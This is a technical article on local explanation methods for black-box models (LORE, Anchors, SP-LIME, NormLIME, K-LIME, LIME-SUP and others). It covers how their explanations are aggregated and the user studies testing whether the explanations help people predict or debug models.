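Each square bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if not, and d is a distance between 0 and 1. The program runs once with the input's own class as the wanted class and once with the opposite class. In the second run, a copy in the opposite class at a distance of 0.4 scores 1.6, while a copy in the original class at a distance of 0.1 scores 0.9. The copies that survive this run are therefore as close to the input as possible but on the other side of the boundary. The two runs give the tree about equal numbers of copies from each class.

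For example, suppose the model denies a loan to a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800. The applicant's path through the tree gives the rule "age 25 or under, clerk, income 900 or less: deny". LORE then counts how many conditions the applicant fails on each path that ends in "grant". Two paths need only one change, either an income above 900 or a different job. LORE keeps these as "counterfactual rules" and leaves out two other paths that need two changes.

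These rules come from the tree, so the black box may not follow them. When Guidotti and colleagues altered inputs as the counterfactual rules suggested, the black box and the tree agreed on the altered inputs only 59% of the time on average, compared with 96% on the original inputs. A bank should therefore run the altered application through its model before passing on the suggestion, which takes only one query. It should also remove suggestions the applicant can't act on. One example in the paper reverses a high-risk score by changing the defendant's race, which could be evidence of discrimination but isn't advice the defendant can use.

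### How LORE compares with LIME and Anchors

Guidotti and colleagues compared the methods on income, credit and criminal-justice data, using a random forest, a neural network and a support vector machine as black boxes. LORE's tree agreed with the black box on the explained input more often than LIME's surrogate did in six of the nine combinations of dataset and black box. For random forests, LORE agreed 90% to 94% of the time and LIME 82% to 88%. For the neural network on income data, LIME agreed more often, at 99.8% compared with 92% for LORE.

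LORE's rules had about the same precision as anchors and greater coverage. They were also more stable. Across ten explanations of the same input from the neural networks and support vector machines, the average Jaccard index between the features in the rules was 0.69 to 0.87 for LORE and 0.32 to 0.79 for Anchors.

LORE's own developers ran these tests, and the precision figures are hard to compare. They measured each rule's precision on a neighbourhood set, and half of LORE's samples come from the opposite class by design, so 95% precision on those samples is not equivalent to 95% precision on ordinary customers. The paper also describes LORE as parameter-free, although someone has to set the number of samples, the number of generations and the rates of swapping and mutation.

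In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, a group that included three members of the LORE team, applied both methods to two people in the income data. For a 19-year-old with a low predicted income, the anchor had two conditions: education no higher than college and marital status within a particular range of codes. It had a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.37. For a 35-year-old with a high predicted income, the anchor needed five conditions and had a coverage of only 0.01.

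LORE's rules for the same two people relied on partly different features. They included conditions such as "Race > 0.86" and "Occupation > −0.34", because the program treated coded categories as numbers. Readers need the code book to apply such a rule, so the if-then form alone does not make an explanation readable.

### What Anchors does on text

In the 2018 article, the program replaces words outside the rule with similar words of the same grammatical type, but the Anchors package replaces them with the placeholder "UNK" by default. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) notes that the package also looks for the shortest rule that passes, because shorter rules tend to have greater coverage and length is easier to compute than coverage.

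Lopardo and colleagues showed that the Anchors package in effect replaces each word outside the rule with probability one half. It treats each occurrence of a repeated word independently, whereas LIME removes all occurrences together. Their other theorems concern an idealised version of Anchors that checks every rule, keeps the shortest ones that pass, and chooses the most precise of those. The black box works on TF-IDF values, so replacing a word with "UNK" has the same effect as deleting it.

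The separate coin tosses can make a necessary word disappear from the explanation. Suppose the black box calls a review positive only if it contains both "very" and "good". For "Food is very good!", the anchor correctly includes both words. If a review contains "very" five times, the rule "good" fails only if the sampler removes all five, which has a probability of (1/2)⁵, or 3.1%. "Good" alone therefore has a precision of 96.9% and passes. With four occurrences, its precision is 93.75%, so the rule needs both words. Lopardo and colleagues ran the package 100 times on each kind of review, and "very" usually dropped out of the rule at the fifth occurrence.

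For linear models, Anchors adds words in descending order of their coefficient multiplied by their rarity in the collection, until the rule passes. It never includes a word that counts against the prediction. Suppose that six words contribute +3, +2, +1, −1, −1 and −1 to a score, and the review is positive if the total is above zero. A rule requiring only the first word has a precision of 97%, compared with 84% for the second and 75% for the third. The anchor is the first word alone, so the reader can't tell that half of the words made the review less positive, which LIME's bar chart would show.

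To test this result, the team trained a logistic model on three sets of reviews and compared the package's anchors with the words that the theory predicts. Over all positive reviews, the average Jaccard index was 0.69 for restaurants, 0.35 for Yelp and 0.32 for IMDB. It rose to 0.82, 0.80 and 0.59 for reviews to which the model gave a probability below 0.75. When the model is very confident, many rules of the same length pass and the package picks one more or less at random, so a user who runs it twice may get two valid but different rules.

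Neural networks gave similar results with their gradients in place of the coefficients. The average index was between 0.45 and 0.76 over all positive reviews and mostly higher for uncertain ones. Someone with access to the gradients could therefore find a similar rule without the search.

### Rules that are too long or too easy

Near a decision boundary, almost any change to the input changes the prediction, so a rule has to fix nearly every feature. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a man whom the income model gave a 57% probability of a high salary. His record had 12 features, and his anchor had nine conditions. A reader could learn little from the anchor except that the case was borderline, and the researchers concede that a LIME explanation may be more useful in such cases. People close to the boundary often have the most reason to ask for an explanation.

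The opposite problem arises when nearly all inputs get the same prediction. Suppose a fraud model lets 98% of payments through. For a payment that it lets through, a condition unrelated to fraud, such as "made on a Tuesday", has a precision of about 98% and counts as an anchor. A reader may not realise that the empty rule would do equally well, so the program should report the empty rule's precision too. Ribeiro and colleagues avoided the problem by training their tabular models on balanced data. In the idealised version that Lopardo and colleagues studied, anchors never include a word that the model ignores, but they found that the package's anchors sometimes do.

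Precision also depends on the distribution of perturbed samples. If a model rejects people who have both a low income and high debts, the rule "low income" has a precision of 50% when half of the samples have high debts. When 96% of them do, the same rule is an anchor, although the model has not changed. For tables, the method in the 2018 article holds the columns in the rule fixed and copies all the others from a single real row. This preserves the correlations among the copied columns, but their values can still be inconsistent with the fixed ones. For images, the method pastes another picture over the superpixels outside the rule, and Ribeiro and colleagues warn against comparing the resulting explanations across images.

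Grouping numeric values into bins causes problems for Anchors, as it does for LIME. The Alan Turing Institute warns that Anchors may find no suitable rule if the required precision is too high. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that a rule matching the input exactly always meets the required precision. Both statements can be true, because a rule for tabular data usually specifies a range rather than an exact value. Suppose a model rejects everyone over 40 and accepts a 38-year-old, whose bin runs from 30 to 45. If ages are evenly spread, a third of the samples in that bin are over 40, so no rule can have a precision above 67%, however many other conditions it contains.

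LORE avoids this fault because its tree places the cut-offs where the decisions change. Lopardo and colleagues also describe two later remedies. Before searching for anchors, Delaunay and colleagues (2020) choose the smallest number of bins that separates the classes. Amoukou and Brunel's (2022) method needs no bins, and its rules can explain numerical predictions as well as classes.

### Making the search faster

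Anchors can be very slow because each round of the search needs new samples for many candidate rules. In tests reported in *MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), explaining one decision by the 8-billion-parameter language model Llama 3 took more than eight minutes on average.

Their method, MAnchors, reuses rules from earlier explanations. Whenever it explains an input from scratch, it stores an unfinished rule with a precision of about 80%. For a new input, it looks for a similar stored input and adapts its rule. If the rule for an earlier review was "best", for instance, it might replace that word with "nice", the closest word in the new review. It then adds conditions in the usual way until the rule reaches a precision of 95%. The next table gives average times per explanation.

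| Black box and task | Anchors | MAnchors | Reduction in samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, income | 0.18 s | 0.10 s | 46% |
| Neural network, income | 0.23 s | 0.12 s | 51% |
| Random forest, income | 8.5 s | 4.0 s | 54% |
| Random forest, sentiment | 32 s | 19 s | 32% |
| Llama 3, sentiment | 513 s | 59 s | 87% |
| YOLOv8, photographs | 61 s | 32 s | 47% |

The speedup is largest where it is most needed, but the rules get slightly worse. For Llama 3, the average rule grew from 4.3 to 5.4 conditions and average coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09. With another language model, Gemma 2, MAnchors was 4.6 times as fast on one set of texts, but coverage fell from 0.17 to 0.13. Yu and colleagues call such changes modest, though this last drop is almost a quarter.

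Their tests also used a δ of 0.6, which they describe as the default for Anchors, whereas the 2018 article used 0.05. By their definition of δ, a rule can then be accepted with only 40% confidence that it reaches the required precision. Setting δ back to 0.05 restores the original guarantee, but both methods can be expected to take longer to run.

The memory doesn't help with a single contested decision, because it starts empty and, in these tests, took up to 100 inputs per category to fill. It also makes each explanation depend on earlier ones, so two banks with the same model could give the same applicant different rules because they had previously explained decisions about different customers.

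## Can many local explanations describe the whole model?

Before a shop uses a review classifier, it has to judge how the classifier will behave on thousands of reviews, and an explanation of one prediction isn't enough for that. A program can select a few reviews with their explanations for someone to read, or combine the explanations of many reviews into one summary, such as a ranking of words. *Optimal Local Explainer Aggregation for Interpretable Prediction* (2020) describes combining explanations as a middle option between explaining a single prediction and fitting one simple model to all the predictions.

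### Choosing which explanations to show

Ribeiro and colleagues proposed a method for choosing in the same 2016 article as LIME. They called it SP-LIME, for "submodular pick". The user sets a budget B, the number of explanations they are willing to read. The program explains every review in a collection and puts the absolute values of the coefficients in a matrix W, with one row per review and one column per word. Each word then gets an importance score, the square root of its column total:

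Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ).

| Review | great | terrible | refund | sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.25 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.16 |
| D | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Column total | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Importance | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The value of a set of reviews V is the total importance of the words that appear in at least one of their explanations:

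c(V) = Σⱼ Iⱼ · [Wᵢⱼ > 0 for some review i in V].

The bracket is again 1 or 0, so a word counts only once, however many of the chosen reviews contain it.

Suppose the program can pick only two reviews. Review A is worth 1.0 + 0.8 = 1.8, more than any other, so the program picks it first. Adding B would then gain 0.6 for "refund", adding C would gain 0.4 for "sound", and adding D would gain nothing, because A already contains "great". The program picks B, for a total of 2.4. Reviews B and C would have been better, since together they contain all four words and are worth 2.8.

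Checking every possible set would have found that pair, but there are more than 10²¹ ways to choose six reviews from 10,000. Choosing step by step is much faster, and it guarantees a minimum share of the best value because c is submodular, meaning that a review never adds more to a large set than it would to a smaller set inside it. Adding all B reviews of the best set would at least close the gap between the current value and the best one, so at least one of them would close at least 1/B of it. After B choices, at most (1 − 1/B)^B of the gap remains. This is always less than 1/e (37%), so the program reaches at least 1 − 1/e (63%) of the best value. With B = 2 the guarantee is 75%, or 2.1 in this example.

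The guarantee applies to c, which is a crude measure of what a reader learns. A word in an explanation counts the same whether its coefficient is 0.001 or 0.50. If a table has ten columns and every explanation includes all ten, every customer would have the same value, and the choice between them would be arbitrary unless the program treats each bin as a separate feature.

People shown explanations selected by SP-LIME chose the better of two classifiers more often than people shown randomly selected ones. In *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019) object that Ribeiro and colleagues compared SP-LIME only with random selection and never tested the importance score itself.

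### Four ways to rank the same words

The importance scores already summarise the model, and the square root does not affect their order. Because the scores favour words that appear often, van der Linden and colleagues proposed two alternatives. One is a word's average absolute coefficient across the reviews whose explanations include it.

The other, homogeneity-weighted importance, reduces the score of a word whose importance is spread over several predicted classes. The program computes the word's importance separately for each class, converts the results to shares p that add up to 1, and calculates their entropy, H = −Σ p·log p. This is zero when all the importance lies in one class. It then multiplies the word's original score by

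1 − (H − H_min)/(H_max − H_min),

where H_min and H_max are the lowest and highest entropies of any word.

Ahern, Noack and colleagues (2019), in *NormLime*, also average over the explanations that include a word, but they weight each coefficient by its share of the explanation it comes from. If w is the list of coefficients for one review, word j contributes

|wⱼ| · |wⱼ| / Σₖ|wₖ|.

For "great", the average of the three contributions is (0.25²/0.65 + 0.25²/0.61 + 0.50²/0.50)/3 = 0.23. The next table applies all four formulas to the matrix above, assuming the black box classifies review D as positive and the others as negative.

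| Word | SP-LIME importance | Average | NormLIME | Homogeneity-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0 |
| terrible | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| refund | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| sound | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.40 |

Each formula puts the words in a different order. "Refund" has the highest average, based on a single review. "Great" comes first under two formulas but last under another, which always gives zero to the word with the highest entropy. Half of the total for "great" comes from the positive review and half from the negative ones, so it would get zero even if its coefficient favoured the positive class in every review. This formula uses absolute values, so it can't distinguish a word with inconsistent effects from one with a consistent effect that appears in both kinds of review.

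### Testing a ranking

A ranking of words does not predict scores, so nobody can compute its R² against the black box. van der Linden and colleagues instead deleted words from each document in the order of the global ranking and recorded how far the probability of the predicted class fell. For K deletions, their measure is the average over documents of

(1/(K + 1)) · Σ [f(x) − f(x without its top k words)],

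summed from k = 0 to K. A good ranking gives a high value after only a few deletions.

They explained two neural networks, one that classified 3,000 sentences from reviews as positive or negative and one that sorted newsgroup posts into 20 topics. Deleting words in order of their SP-LIME score was only slightly more effective than deleting them at random, and the first few deletions were no better than random. The two alternatives, averaging and homogeneity weighting, both did clearly better. Averaging was slightly ahead on the reviews, and homogeneity weighting was ahead by more on the newsgroups. With 20 topics, a word that matters for only one of them is a useful clue, so it makes more sense to penalize words that matter for many.

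The SP-LIME score had ranked common words and punctuation among the top ten for several topics. The likely reason, according to *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (2023), is that small random errors add up. Suppose that the black box ignores "the", but sampling noise gives it a coefficient of about ±0.01 in each of 1,000 reviews. The absolute values add up to about 10, while those for "refund", with a coefficient of −0.36 in 20 reviews, add up to 7.2. Averaging puts "refund" far ahead, but the average for "the" stays at about 0.01 however many reviews there are, because absolute errors can't cancel.

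Averages of absolute scores are common. In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2022) call them "makeshift" global attributions because many interpretability tools compute them from methods not designed to describe a whole model.

Ahern and colleagues tested NormLIME on a network that recognises handwritten digits. They asked 83 people with graduate degrees which of four pictures best captured the important parts of each digit. NormLIME got 939 of the 1,660 votes, LIME got 438, and two gradient methods split the rest. The participants could judge whether a picture looked like a particular digit, but they couldn't judge which pixels the network used.

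In their numerical test, Ahern and colleagues removed the pixels that each method ranked lowest and retrained the network. Removing half the pixels caused no extra error with NormLIME's ranking, but added about a quarter of a percentage point or more with LIME's. When they removed 60% or more, LIME did better than NormLIME. A retrained network can learn to use pixels that the original ignored. Ahern and colleagues acknowledge that the test therefore measures how useful the pixels are for recognising digits rather than how much the original network relied on them.

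Both tests also used a different LIME ranking from the 2016 one. Ahern and colleagues took the square root of the sum of squared coefficients, whereas SP-LIME takes the square root of the sum of absolute coefficients. A word with a single coefficient of 0.50 outranks a word with a hundred coefficients of 0.01 under their formula (0.50 to 0.10), but ranks below it under SP-LIME's (0.71 to 1.0). NormLIME therefore beat a version of LIME that already gave frequent words with small coefficients less weight than SP-LIME does.

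### What gets lost in an average

Keeping the signs doesn't solve the problem. In the earlier age example, a wide kernel gives the four age bins coefficients of +0.4, 0, −0.4 and 0. If each bin holds a quarter of the customers, the average is zero. The same happens for every column in such a table, whatever the black box does, because each coefficient is proportional to the gap between its bin's average score and the overall average, and those gaps add up to zero. The average absolute coefficient is 0.2, which shows that age matters but not which ages have high risk.

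With a wide kernel, a ten-column table like this has only 40 possible coefficients, so printing them all in a grid is better than averaging them. The grid would contain everything in thousands of separate explanations except the sampling noise.

Averaging many explanations can also correct an error in a single one. The linear column with five bins had a coefficient of zero in the middle bin, but its coefficients in the other four are −10λ, −5λ, +5λ and +10λ, so its average absolute coefficient is 6λ and it no longer looks irrelevant. But averaging doesn't remove errors that all the explanations share. If LIME fills hidden patches with their mean colour, it will underestimate the importance of colour in every photograph, however many are averaged.

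Coefficients from different explanations can also differ in scale. In the earlier TF-IDF example, the same word got 0.7 in a short review and 0.14 in a long one, so short reviews dominate the total across reviews. Van der Linden and colleagues note that a coefficient's size also depends on the prediction the surrogate has to reproduce. NormLIME's weighting does not remove the difference. If the word accounts for half of the total coefficient size within each explanation, it contributes 0.35 from the short review and 0.07 from the long one, still a ratio of five to one. Averaging the shares alone would give the word 0.5 in both cases, but a share of 0.5 could also come from an explanation in which every coefficient is close to zero, and the average would count that noise in full.

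Local explanations of photographs usually can't be averaged, because their features don't correspond from one picture to the next. The seventh superpixel may be sky in one picture and part of a dog in another, whereas "terrible" is the same word in every review. Ribeiro and colleagues said that an importance score for images would have to use something comparable between pictures, such as colour histograms, and left the question open. NormLIME could average explanations of digit images pixel by pixel because the digits were all centred and about the same size.

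### Fitting one surrogate per region

A program can divide the data into regions and fit one linear surrogate in each, instead of combining explanations afterwards. Suppose customers' ages are spread evenly between 20 and 70, and a model's risk score is lowest at 45 and rises with the square of the distance from 45. One straight line fitted to all the customers is flat and has an R² of 0. Two lines, one on each side of 45, slope in opposite directions and together have an R² of 0.94. The reader sees both slopes and the age at which the effect changes direction.

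Hall, Gill and colleagues (2017) describe K-LIME, part of their company's software, in *Machine Learning Interpretability with H2O Driverless AI*. K-LIME finds its regions by k-means clustering, which groups rows of the training data that lie close together. It fits a linear model to the black box's predictions in each cluster, without perturbed samples, and chooses the number of clusters that gives the highest R². It also fits one linear model to all the data and uses that model for any cluster with fewer than 20 members.

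Each customer's explanation comes from the linear model for their cluster, with each coefficient multiplied by the customer's value for that variable. In one credit-card example, the black box gave a customer a 0.740 probability of default and the surrogate gave 0.817. Of the surrogate's figure, 0.418 was the constant and 0.251 came from a payment that was two months late. Hall and colleagues regard the match as acceptable, but the gap of 0.077 is larger than any other contribution they list. On *Titanic* passenger data, the single linear model for all passengers reproduced about 75% of the variation in the black box's predictions.

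K-means groups customers who resemble each other, regardless of where the black box changes its behaviour. In the age example, it might separate high incomes from low ones and leave a flat line in both groups. According to H2O's documentation, *Interpreting a Model*, H2O's program reduces this risk in tables with more than six features by clustering only on the features that matter most in another surrogate, a random forest. The clusters still don't follow changes in slope.

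Hu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Locally Interpretable Models and Effects based on Supervised Partitioning (LIME-SUP)*, use the black box's predictions to draw the boundaries. Their main version, LIME-SUP-R, works as follows:

1. It fits a linear model to the black box's predictions on all the training rows.
2. It searches for the best way to cut the data in two at some value of one variable, fitting a linear model on each side and comparing the errors.
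3. It cuts each part again in the same way until the fit is good enough or the tree reaches its maximum depth.
4. It removes cuts that do not help on separate validation data, then refits each remaining region with a lasso.

A second version, LIME-SUP-D, splits the input space where the black box's slopes change. The black boxes in the tests were boosted trees, which have no useful slopes, so Hu and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate them and used its slopes instead.

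They tested both versions on data simulated from a known formula and on two sets of bank loans. The table gives R² on test data, with the best of three versions of K-LIME for comparison.

| Data | K-LIME | LIME-SUP-D | LIME-SUP-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 0.679 | 0.830 | 0.831 |
| Personal loans | 0.588 | 0.727 | 0.754 |
| Home loans | 0.962 | 0.967 | 0.975 |

On the simulated data, a single linear model had an R² of about 0.27. LIME-SUP-R first split the data near zero on the variable that the formula squares, as the age example would suggest. The comparison is slightly unfair to K-LIME, because Hu and colleagues wrote their own version of it and fixed the number of clusters to match their trees. The gain on home loans is also very small.

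An overall R² can overstate how well these methods fit the model within each region. For home loans, LIME-SUP-R's overall R² was 0.975, higher than in any of its eight regions, where it ranged from 0.88 to 0.97. The overall figure also includes differences between regions, which a surrogate can reproduce just by giving each region the right average. A region's own R² is more relevant to someone who wants to know why two customers in that region got different scores.

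*GLEAMS* (2024) also divides the input space into rectangular cells with a linear model in each. It then computes both local explanations and global importance from the models' coefficients, without querying the black box again. More cells would improve the fit but give the reader more to study. Eight cells with seven variables each already need up to 56 coefficients and eight constants.

### Merging rules and reusing surrogates

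If-then rules are easier to combine than coefficients because each rule includes the conditions under which it applies. *GLocalX* (Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues, 2021) starts with one local rule per explained input, such as LORE produces, and treats each as a separate rule set. It repeatedly takes the two most similar sets and tries to merge them, keeping the merged set only if it scores well on the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards accuracy and penalises complexity. When no merge passes, it stops and discards the rules that match the black box worst.

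The test matters because a merged rule can cover people whom neither original rule covered. Suppose one rule denies loans to applicants under 25 with incomes below 900, and another denies them to applicants aged 25 to 40 with incomes below 1,200. A merged rule that denies loans to everyone under 40 with an income below 1,200 is shorter, but it also covers a 22-year-old with an income of 1,100. Only the black box's predictions for such people can show whether the merged rule is right. Setzu and colleagues report that small sets of merged rules imitated several black boxes accurately and compared well with methods that build a global model directly.

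*ExplainReduce* (2025) applies a similar idea to surrogates from methods such as LIME and SHAP, reducing a large set of them to a small "proxy set" of simple models that together serve as a global explanation. Unlike a ranking of words, this set can make predictions, so a developer can measure its fidelity on inputs that nobody has explained. This requires knowing which model applies to each new input. LIME-SUP's tree assigns inputs to models through its splits, whereas a collection of separate surrogates needs an additional rule, such as using the one fitted to the most similar input.

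## What evidence is there that these explanations help?

The evidence is mixed. People have used LIME to find flaws in models that they could recognise on sight, and in one study it helped them predict the outputs of a model for tabular data. There is much less evidence that it helps people predict the outputs of text or image models.

Researchers can score explanations by computer, test them on ordinary people doing a simplified task, or test them on experts doing their real work. Sarpong and Commey, who take this distinction from Doshi-Velez and Kim, note that most evaluations of attribution methods involve no people and that tests with experts at work are rare.

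### Simulated users

Ribeiro and colleagues began in 2016 by using simulations to test whether LIME finds the words that a model really uses. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees on the book and DVD reviews, limiting each model to ten words per review. They could then read the words used for each review directly from the model. On average, LIME's ten-word explanations contained more than 90% of those words for both types of model and both sets of reviews.

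That share, called recall, does not penalize wrong words. If a tree used three words for a review, an explanation with those three and seven irrelevant ones would score 100%. Recall also ignores the signs and sizes of the coefficients. The result is good evidence that LIME can find the words a simple model uses, but weaker evidence that it can do so for a network that responds to word order.

Another simulation tested whether explanations help users decide which predictions to trust. Ribeiro and colleagues labelled a random quarter of the words untrustworthy, as if a developer knew they would be useless outside the training data. The researchers counted a prediction as trustworthy if it stayed the same when all those words were removed. The simulated user had only the explanation, so it removed those words from the surrogate and trusted the prediction if the surrogate's output stayed the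 same.

The F1 score combines the share of trusted predictions that were trustworthy with the share of trustworthy predictions that the user trusted. A perfect score is 100. The table shows the range of scores across four types of black box and two sets of reviews.

| Explanation | F1 |
|---|---|
| LIME | 91.8 to 96.7 |
| Gradients of a global surrogate | 81.7 to 94.3 |
| Greedy removal | 45.0 to 58.1 |
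| Random words | 14.2 to 14.8 |

Greedy removal repeatedly deletes the most influential word until the prediction changes or ten words are gone. Part of LIME's lead over it comes from the rules the simulated users followed. Greedy and random lists have no coefficients, so their users distrusted a prediction if the list contained any untrustworthy word. A quarter of the words were untrustworthy, and ten random words avoid all of them only about 6% of the time, so the user given random lists rejected almost every prediction. The gradient method is a fairer comparison because it used the same rule as LIME, and LIME beat it by only about two points when the black box was a random forest.

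Ribeiro and colleagues also simulated a choice between two random forests. They added ten artificial words linked to the class in the training and validation data but not in the test data. The two forests were almost equally accurate on the validation data, but one was at least five percentage points more accurate on the test data. The simulated user chose the better forest more often with LIME's explanations than with those from greedy removal. However, this user recognised every artificial word in the explanations, which a real person might not.

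### Choosing and repairing a classifier

For their first tests with people, Ribeiro and colleagues used the same newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism. They trained one classifier on the original posts and another on a cleaned version, from which they had removed many of the words that would not be useful elsewhere. They collected 819 web pages on each topic to test the classifiers on new material.

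| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup test posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone who compared only the test accuracies would choose the worse classifier, which was barely better than guessing on the web pages.

Crowd workers with a basic knowledge of religion saw both classifiers' explanations side by side for six posts, with up to six words in each explanation, and chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. There were four conditions, with 100 people in each. The explanations came from either LIME or greedy removal, and the posts were chosen either at random or by SP-LIME's method, which favours posts whose explanations together cover the important words. People were good at picking the better classifier in all four conditions, and did best when they saw LIME explanations for posts chosen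 by SP-LIME's method.

No group saw the posts without explanations, so the experiment doesn't show how much the explanations added. Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people looked at many mistakes on the newsgroup data and still missed its problems, so it is more likely that the word lists helped. But the lists produced by greedy removal also worked well, so much of the benefit may have come from seeing any list of influential words.

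In another experiment, crowd workers tried to repair the original classifier. Each worker read ten explanations and marked words to delete, and the researchers retrained the classifier without those words. Ten workers produced ten classifiers, five new workers then improved each of those, and a third round brought the total to 250. A round took 3.6 minutes on average. With SP-LIME's selection, the workers removed an average of 200 words over the three rounds, and at least half of them agreed on 174 of those.

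Accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers did not know the pages existed. This improvement on new data is stronger evidence than a change in anyone's opinion. But it doesn't show that the workers needed LIME, since nobody tried the same task with, for example, a list of the most common words in each class.

### The wolf and the husky

In the best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

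Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course saw ten predictions from a classifier that labelled pictures as wolves or huskies. Eight were correct, but the classifier labelled a husky on snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing the same ten pictures with LIME's explanations.

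| Students who | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but every student saw the explanations second. Some may have noticed the snow only because they looked at the pictures twice, or changed their answer because the researchers repeated the question. A group that saw the pictures twice without explanations would have shown how often this happens. The two mistakes also pointed strongly to snow, which 12 students had mentioned before seeing any explanation.

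The flaw was also easy for LIME to expose, because snow fills whole patches of a photograph and everyone knows that it isn't part of a wolf. By contrast, a doctor who sees a highlighted patch of a scan may not know whether it is medically relevant. The study also had no good classifier, so a student who distrusted every model after seeing an odd explanation would have done well. A fairer test would include both sound and flawed models and count how often people reject the sound ones.

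### Can people predict what the model will do?

Prediction tests don't depend on a planted flaw. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, collected 2,166 predictions from 32 students about neural networks that classified film reviews and incomes. They compared five kinds of explanation in two tests:

- In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and repeated the predictions.
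- In the counterfactual test, students saw an input with the model's output and predicted the output for an altered version. They did this first without an explanation of the original input and then with one.

When the students predicted the model's output for an input, they never saw an explanation of that input, because LIME's explanation would nearly reveal the answer. They also had to answer every question, whereas participants in the Anchors study could say "I don't know". The model was wrong on half of the forward-test inputs, so knowing the correct label did not help the students predict its output.

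The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. Without explanations, the students were right 70.7% of the time on incomes and 62.7% on reviews.

| Explanation | Incomes | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +11.3 (2.4 to 20.1) | +1.0 (−8.6 to 10.6) |
| Anchors | +5.0 (−3.6 to 13.6) | +1.7 (−7.7 to 11.1) |
| Four methods together | +0.3 (−10.0 to 10.6) | +3.8 (−7.3 to 14.9) |

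LIME's gain on incomes was the only clear one among the ten combinations of method and dataset, with a p-value of 0.014. If no method worked and the ten tests were independent, there would still be a 13% chance of at least one p-value that low, so the result is encouraging but needs repeating. The null results are uncertain too, since the interval for LIME on reviews includes a gain of ten points.

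One of the failures suggests why LIME might help less on text. The model had rated as positive a review that called a film "bittersweet" and "rich with human events". When the wording was changed to "teary" and "vibrant with devoid events", the prediction became negative. LIME's surrogate had a constant of 0.91, and none of its five words had a coefficient as large as 0.04, so a reader would have expected no change. The coefficients describe how the prediction changes when words are removed from the review, so they contain no information about a new word such as "devoid".

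*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) replaced the students with a trained program. After 16 training examples, the program was right 94% of the time with LIME, 89% with Anchors and 82% with no explanation, the same ranking as in the student results on income data. But the program was given the explanation for each prediction it had to guess, a setup Hase and Bansal had avoided. After 1,000 examples, it was right every time with LIME, perhaps because it had learned to read the answer from the coefficients.

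### Results from 2025 and 2026

In *Explaining Facial Expression Recognition*, Nahulanthran, Tian and colleagues (2025) divided 280 people into seven groups and had them predict which emotion a network would assign to photographs of faces. One group had no explanations, and three had one each of LIME, SHAP and gradient-based saliency maps. The other three had descriptions of facial movements such as "nose wrinkler", highlighted landmarks on the face, or both. The researchers attributed better understanding to the descriptions, with or without highlights, but not to highlights alone. Highlighting the mouth doesn't show whether a smile or parted lips affected the prediction.

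However, the descriptions may have given participants a hint about the answer. A second network generated them using the first network's emotion scores as part of its input, and participants saw them beside the photographs they had to judge.

Even a perfectly accurate highlight may not be enough. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 200 people on artificial time series with a simulated classifier, so the researchers knew exactly which stretch of each series decided its class. They made heatmaps like those of an attribution method and varied how much the heatmaps overlapped the deciding stretch. Each participant saw only one level of overlap, practised on 20 series with feedback, and then predicted the class of 20 more.

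Participants were less accurate with 70% or 55% overlap than with 100%, but no less accurate with 55% than with 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with perfect heatmaps, only some participants did much better than chance, and some who predicted well described the wrong pattern when asked what the classifier used. The heatmaps did not come from LIME, but the result gives reason not to assume that a small gain in fidelity will help readers.

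A bad explanation can also leave people worse off than no explanation. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments, including one with 242 participants, in which people predicted the decisions of image classifiers. A control group trained with maps that marked whatever stood out to the eye, regardless of what the classifier used. These maps made people worse at predicting its decisions.

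Researchers now run similar tests on language models. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the counterfactual test to compare attributions put into words with the reasons a language model writes for its own answers. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that, in comparisons by Hong and Roth, the written reasons were substantially more useful for prediction. It also warns that a language model standing in for the human predictor can make predictions without using the explanation. Such tests therefore need a condition without explanations, just as tests with people do.

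### Do readers understand the chart?

Dieber and Kirrane (2020), in *Why model why?*, showed LIME's standard chart for a rain forecast to six people, three of whom knew some machine learning. All six had trouble with the coefficient bars. Humidity had a bar of 0.31 in favour of rain, although the model gave rain a probability of only 0.21. The two numbers are compatible, but the chart didn't explain that the probability comes from the black box and the bar from the surrogate, which also has a constant and negative coefficients.

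Only one person explained the prediction in the way Dieber and Kirrane counted as correct, by saying that the numbers beside the bars determine it. That answer is wrong, because the surrogate only imitates the black box. After a short lesson, the average rating for how well people could interpret the chart rose from 3.66 to 7.66 out of 10. Four people doubted the explanation because they noticed that R² was low, so showing R² seems worthwhile if someone explains it.

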